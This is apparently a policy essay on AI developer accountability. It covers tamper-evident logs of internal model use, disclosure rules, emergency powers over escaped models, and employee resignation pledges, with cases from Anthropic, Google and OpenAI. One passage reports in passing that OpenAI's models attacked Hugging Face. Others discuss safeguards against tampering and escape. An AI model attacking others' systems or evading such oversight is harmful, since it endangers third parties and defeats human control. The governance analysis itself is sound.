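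Logs would let others check what happened. Davidson and colleagues recommend logging how staff use internal models and reviewing the logs for attempts to tamper with a model or its safeguards. To assure outsiders that nobody has edited the logs, a company could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with an independent body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the log later.

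Governments could also penalize violations quickly. Davidson and colleagues want governments to write such safeguards into contracts for AI systems, and Stix and colleagues suggest offering cooperative companies help with energy and security. A government could suspend a contract or a power supply much faster than a court could impose a fine. A company also can't change a contract on its own, as it can an internal policy.

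Some secrecy would still be legitimate, so the norm needs a public rule about when to allow it. The Seoul commitments of 2024 partly supply one by letting companies withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. Companies that do so should share the details with trusted bodies such as their own governments. The table shows how this might work, using proposals from Belfield and from Stix and colleagues.

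| Subject | What the public could learn | What a trusted body could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A planned training run | Its dates and computing power, unless the commercial harm outweighs the benefit | The same, plus the location and owner of the data centre |
| Expected abilities | Whether the model may approach a risk threshold, with the same exception | The full risk assessment |
| Security | Whether it is good enough to meet the company's commitments | The level of protection and the specific measures |
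| Models used only internally | Who oversees them and under what rules | Test results and safeguards, before staff begin using the model |

The Seoul wording is weak because it lets the company decide what is too sensitive to disclose. A better rule would require the company to tell an outside body what kind of information it is withholding, from whom and until when, and would let that body overrule the company.

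### Dangerous information and emergencies

Openness can be a harmful unilateral act. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Bostrom and colleagues note that only four governments were thought to have known the secret, and all had kept it. A developer that announced a dangerous method in the name of transparency would likewise be deciding for everyone else. Stix and colleagues would also tell the public little about an internal model's abilities, because publishing them might push competitors to race.

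This objection is a good reason not to require AI developers to publish everything, but they should still have to consult someone. After two studies that some people thought could help with biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen such papers and seek outside advice before publishing them. Similarly, an AI developer could take a dangerous finding to a small group with secure systems and the technical knowledge to judge it.

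Choosing that group is difficult. Stix and colleagues want access to narrow as models become more capable, while Davidson and colleagues fear that narrow access would help someone seize power. They consider heads of state among the most likely to do so, so telling one senior official could make the problem worse. A company could limit how many people use a model while letting more people, including legislators, auditors and the executive branch, see how they use it. This would only partly satisfy Davidson and colleagues, who also want several independent groups to have the capabilities themselves so that none has a decisive advantage.

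Emergencies are harder still, because a developer might have only hours to respond to an escaped model or stolen weights. But people who expect disaster will see more emergencies than there are. Suppose one situation in a hundred leaves no time to consult, and an executive recognises all of these but also mistakes 5% of the others for emergencies. About five in six of the emergencies the executive declares will be false.

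A workable exception would distinguish between stopping one's own system and acting against other people. A developer should always be free to shut down its own model or training run without asking, since it can usually restart later, but it should not attack a competitor's computers on its own judgement. For cases in between, such as cutting off a service that hospitals rely on, Stix and colleagues recommend that companies and governments agree on emergency plans in advance, while there is time to consult, and that a government agency be able to order remedies.

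Any emergency power should also expire quickly. A company might have to notify the outside body within a day and stop within three days unless the body approved an extension. The body could then intervene while the company still needed its permission to continue.

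## Pledges by individual employees

Employees can limit what they will take part in without waiting for a company or government to set up an outside body. They can write down in advance which events would make them object publicly, refuse a task or resign, and then tell their colleagues and manager.

Writing down conditions for resigning before joining helps because companies can abandon a safety promise in small steps. Each step may seem too minor to resign over, and by the last one the employee has friends, shares and an unfinished project at the company. A written list gives them a fixed standard for judging the company's conduct. Telling other people about the list makes it more embarrassing to ignore, and warns the company which decisions might lead the employee to resign.

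A company can amend its own safety policy but not an employee's pledge. The employee can amend the pledge, and has a strong reason to, because keeping a promise to resign is expensive. If resigning means losing $1 million in unvested shares (shares that the employee receives only by staying longer), the employee will keep the promise only if shame or conscience outweighs the money.

### Conditions that depend on a policy the company can change

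Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, published some of his conditions for leaving. He wrote them down before he joined, or later as subjects such as the RSP came up. Some were hard lines and others depended on his best judgement, but he would not count his pay or planned donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. He said he would quit if:

- he thought Anthropic was bad for the world on balance
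- Anthropic abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement
- Anthropic severely or wilfully violated the RSP, or misled the public about it
- he lost trust in the integrity of its leaders.

After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, in February 2026, critics asked whether it had met the third condition. Hatfield-Dodds said it had not, because updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". He also thought version 3.0 was a better response to a world where governments had done less than he had hoped. Williams and Freund partly support him, because Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had.

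One critic asked what could count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy once it became too burdensome. Hatfield-Dodds gave five examples, including knowingly misleading content in a Risk Report, retaliation against someone who reports non-compliance, and going ahead on grounds of marginal risk without approval from the board and the trust. Another critic, addressing the second half of the condition, said that many people had understood the RSP to mean "we won't do this" and that Anthropic had let them believe it, which arguably misled the public.

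The condition failed to settle the matter because it referred to a document that Anthropic could change. If Hatfield-Dodds had written "I will leave if Anthropic drops its promise to pause", everyone would have known in February that the condition had been met. He might then have regretted the wording, since he thinks the new policy is better. A pledge could allow for this by requiring the employee either to leave or to explain publicly, within a month, why they are staying. His five examples are much more precise than the original condition, but several depend on rules in version 3.0, which Anthropic can also rewrite.

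### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

In 2018 Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and other senior Google staff pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says the contract reportedly had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's contract, which some analysts thought had wide loopholes.

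Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules. More than 250 colleagues signed a petition he organised asking Dean to fight for limits, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner hoped Dean would threaten to resign. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but neither he nor Hassabis left over the deal. Turner resigned on 9 June, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several other employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal.

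Turner sees three honest options for someone in Dean's position: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or quit. Hatfield-Dodds took the first option when critics challenged him. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal, but this is a guess because Turner did not see what Google's executives said to one another. The word "support" is vague enough for a signatory to argue that selling a general-purpose model does not count. But a signatory who believes this should say so, because otherwise others cannot tell whether they still hold to the pledge.

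### Leo Gao's pledge for safety staff

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a pledge that would apply to employees' everyday work, before they considered resigning. Signatories would promise not to work on capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful. Before joining any project, even one described as safety research, they would ask whether it did more good than harm. They would resist being drawn to other work because it brings promotions and respect more easily. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the leading companies who would criticise their ideas.

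Some people replied that safety staff help these companies build more powerful AI whatever they work on, so they should quit. Others thought the pledge would make researchers too cautious, because it is easier to see that a project has improved a model than that it has made one safer. Safety work can also be hard to separate from work that improves models. Training chatbots on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research but also made them far more useful and easier to sell. Gao said the pledge would have ruled out working directly on improving that method, and reported having followed roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI without a formal pledge.

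Another commenter would rather have staff choose the project with the greatest overall benefit, counting any harm from faster progress. This is sensible in principle, but employees tend to overestimate the good their own work does, and a flat rule against capabilities work partly corrects for that. Colleagues can also check the flat rule more easily, since they can often see what someone is building but not how that person weighed the benefits.

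The only penalty for breaking Gao's pledge is embarrassment. One sceptic cited Turner's experience at Google as evidence that people take such promises lightly. Others suggested that staff donate part of their pay to safety work to make up for any harm, but a person who believes the donations do good has another reason to keep earning. One commenter proposed that staff give everything they earn above about $100,000 to a charity they do not think especially effective. Few people would accept this rule, but it would remove most of the financial reason to stay.

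### Stopping work only if enough colleagues do

A researcher who walks out alone may lose a great deal without changing anything. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional commitment to address this problem. Each signatory would agree to stop working on more advanced models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed the same statement. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The idea came partly from biologists' agreement to halt research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

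The proposal would set N and K after a survey of what researchers would accept. It names seven possible companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each company independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise that to 33%, but researchers elsewhere might then refuse to sign. A single number also works poorly for companies of different sizes, since losing 50 people could cripple a small laboratory but barely slow Google.

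The length of the stoppage, K, is equally hard to choose. One commenter estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would let them catch up unless enough staff at the less trustworthy developers also took part. A stoppage of a few weeks would avoid this but leave little time for safety research or legislation.

To protect signatories, a website would show only how many there were at each company, under labels such as "Organisation A". The organisers would still have to confirm that each person worked where they claimed, and according to the proposal, every way of checking a work email address carries some risk. Somebody could add false names and trigger a walkout if the checks were weak, but strict checks would create a list of signatories that employers would want to see.

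Anonymity also makes the promise easier to break, because a signatory whose name nobody knows can keep working without embarrassment once the threshold is reached. The organisers could keep names secret until that point and then reveal them to the other signatories. Some systems for reporting sexual assault similarly hold an accusation until enough people have named the same person.

### What leaving costs

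In 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Someone who leaves over safety may have no such offer. Turner was unemployed when he wrote about his resignation, and when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing equity he had already earned.

Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country. People in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Nonprofit research organisations can often hire them outside the annual visa limit, but would need real work for them and enough money to hire many people at once. A union would offer limited protection, because American companies do not have to bargain over business strategy and can permanently replace workers who strike for better terms.

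Resigning also ends most of an employee's influence over the company. If the most cautious people leave, their replacements will probably worry less about risk, and the next dangerous proposal may meet less resistance. This argument for staying is stronger when time is short, because the employee may expect the most important decisions within months. But the same argument can excuse staying indefinitely, since there will always be another important decision ahead. Employees may also be losing bargaining power as AI takes over more of the research, so a threat to resign is probably more effective now than it will be later.

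### Do personal commitment contracts work?

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a personal commitment on smokers in the southern Philippines. Bank staff approached 2,000 smokers and offered a contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Those who signed paid at least 50 pesos (about $1) into an account and could add money, but could not withdraw it for six months. A bank employee visited most of them every week to collect deposits. After the six months, the signers took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed or missed the test lost it to charity.

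Only 83 people signed, or 11% of those offered the contract. On average they staked about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Six months after the contracts ended, when no deposits were at stake, the researchers gave a surprise test to everyone they could find. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group. The control group's pass rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how the researchers counted people they had not tested, so the offer raised the pass rate by over a third.

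The contracts may explain only part of this effect. About two-thirds of the signers failed the first test, and 21 of the 83 passed the second. About seven of them would have passed anyway if they had quit at the control group's lowest pass rate. The other 14 or so amount to a little under two percentage points of the 781 people who were offered a contract, which is about half of the smallest estimate. The rest of the effect may be due to chance, or to people who turned the contract down but tried to quit after hearing about it. Karlan was also president of a company that offered such contracts online, and Zinman advised it.

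Unlike the smokers' commitment, a typical staff pledge has no clear test of whether it was kept and no bank holding the money. The smokers also wanted the result for themselves, while an employee who resigns gives up money mainly for other people's benefit.

Most people avoid putting their own money at risk. *Testing Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an American trial with 2,538 participants. Some were offered $800 for quitting, while others had to deposit $150, which they would lose if they failed, for a chance at $650. Physician's Weekly reports that 90% accepted the reward programmes and fewer than 15% accepted those with deposits. Overall, 16% of people quit in the reward programmes, compared with 10% in the deposit programmes. A pledge might therefore attract more signatures if a fund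 guaranteed a year's salary to employees who resigned over a named breach than if they had to bear the whole loss themselves.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He is not known to have published any conditions for leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He feared that the race would force Anthropic to cut corners, but had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, so a pledge to leave over a broken promise would not have applied to him.

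The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He stayed at the company, so employees who share an alarming estimate of the risk can disagree about whether to leave.

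Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. But congressional leaders showed little urgency. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and the House had only four working days left before the November election.

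Coxon started that burst of attention, but many of the conditions for it were already in place. The public had turned against new data centres earlier in the year, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and AI company employees had published "Pacing the Frontier" the same month. Lichtenberg also notes that a claim can spread mainly because people keep seeing others repeat it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Leike, or that giving up his shares persuaded people.

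The attention did not quickly produce a federal law, but New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One bill before the council, which Menin sponsored, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines collected from AI companies whose violations they reported. It would offer nothing to someone who, like Coxon, resigned over a danger that broke no law.
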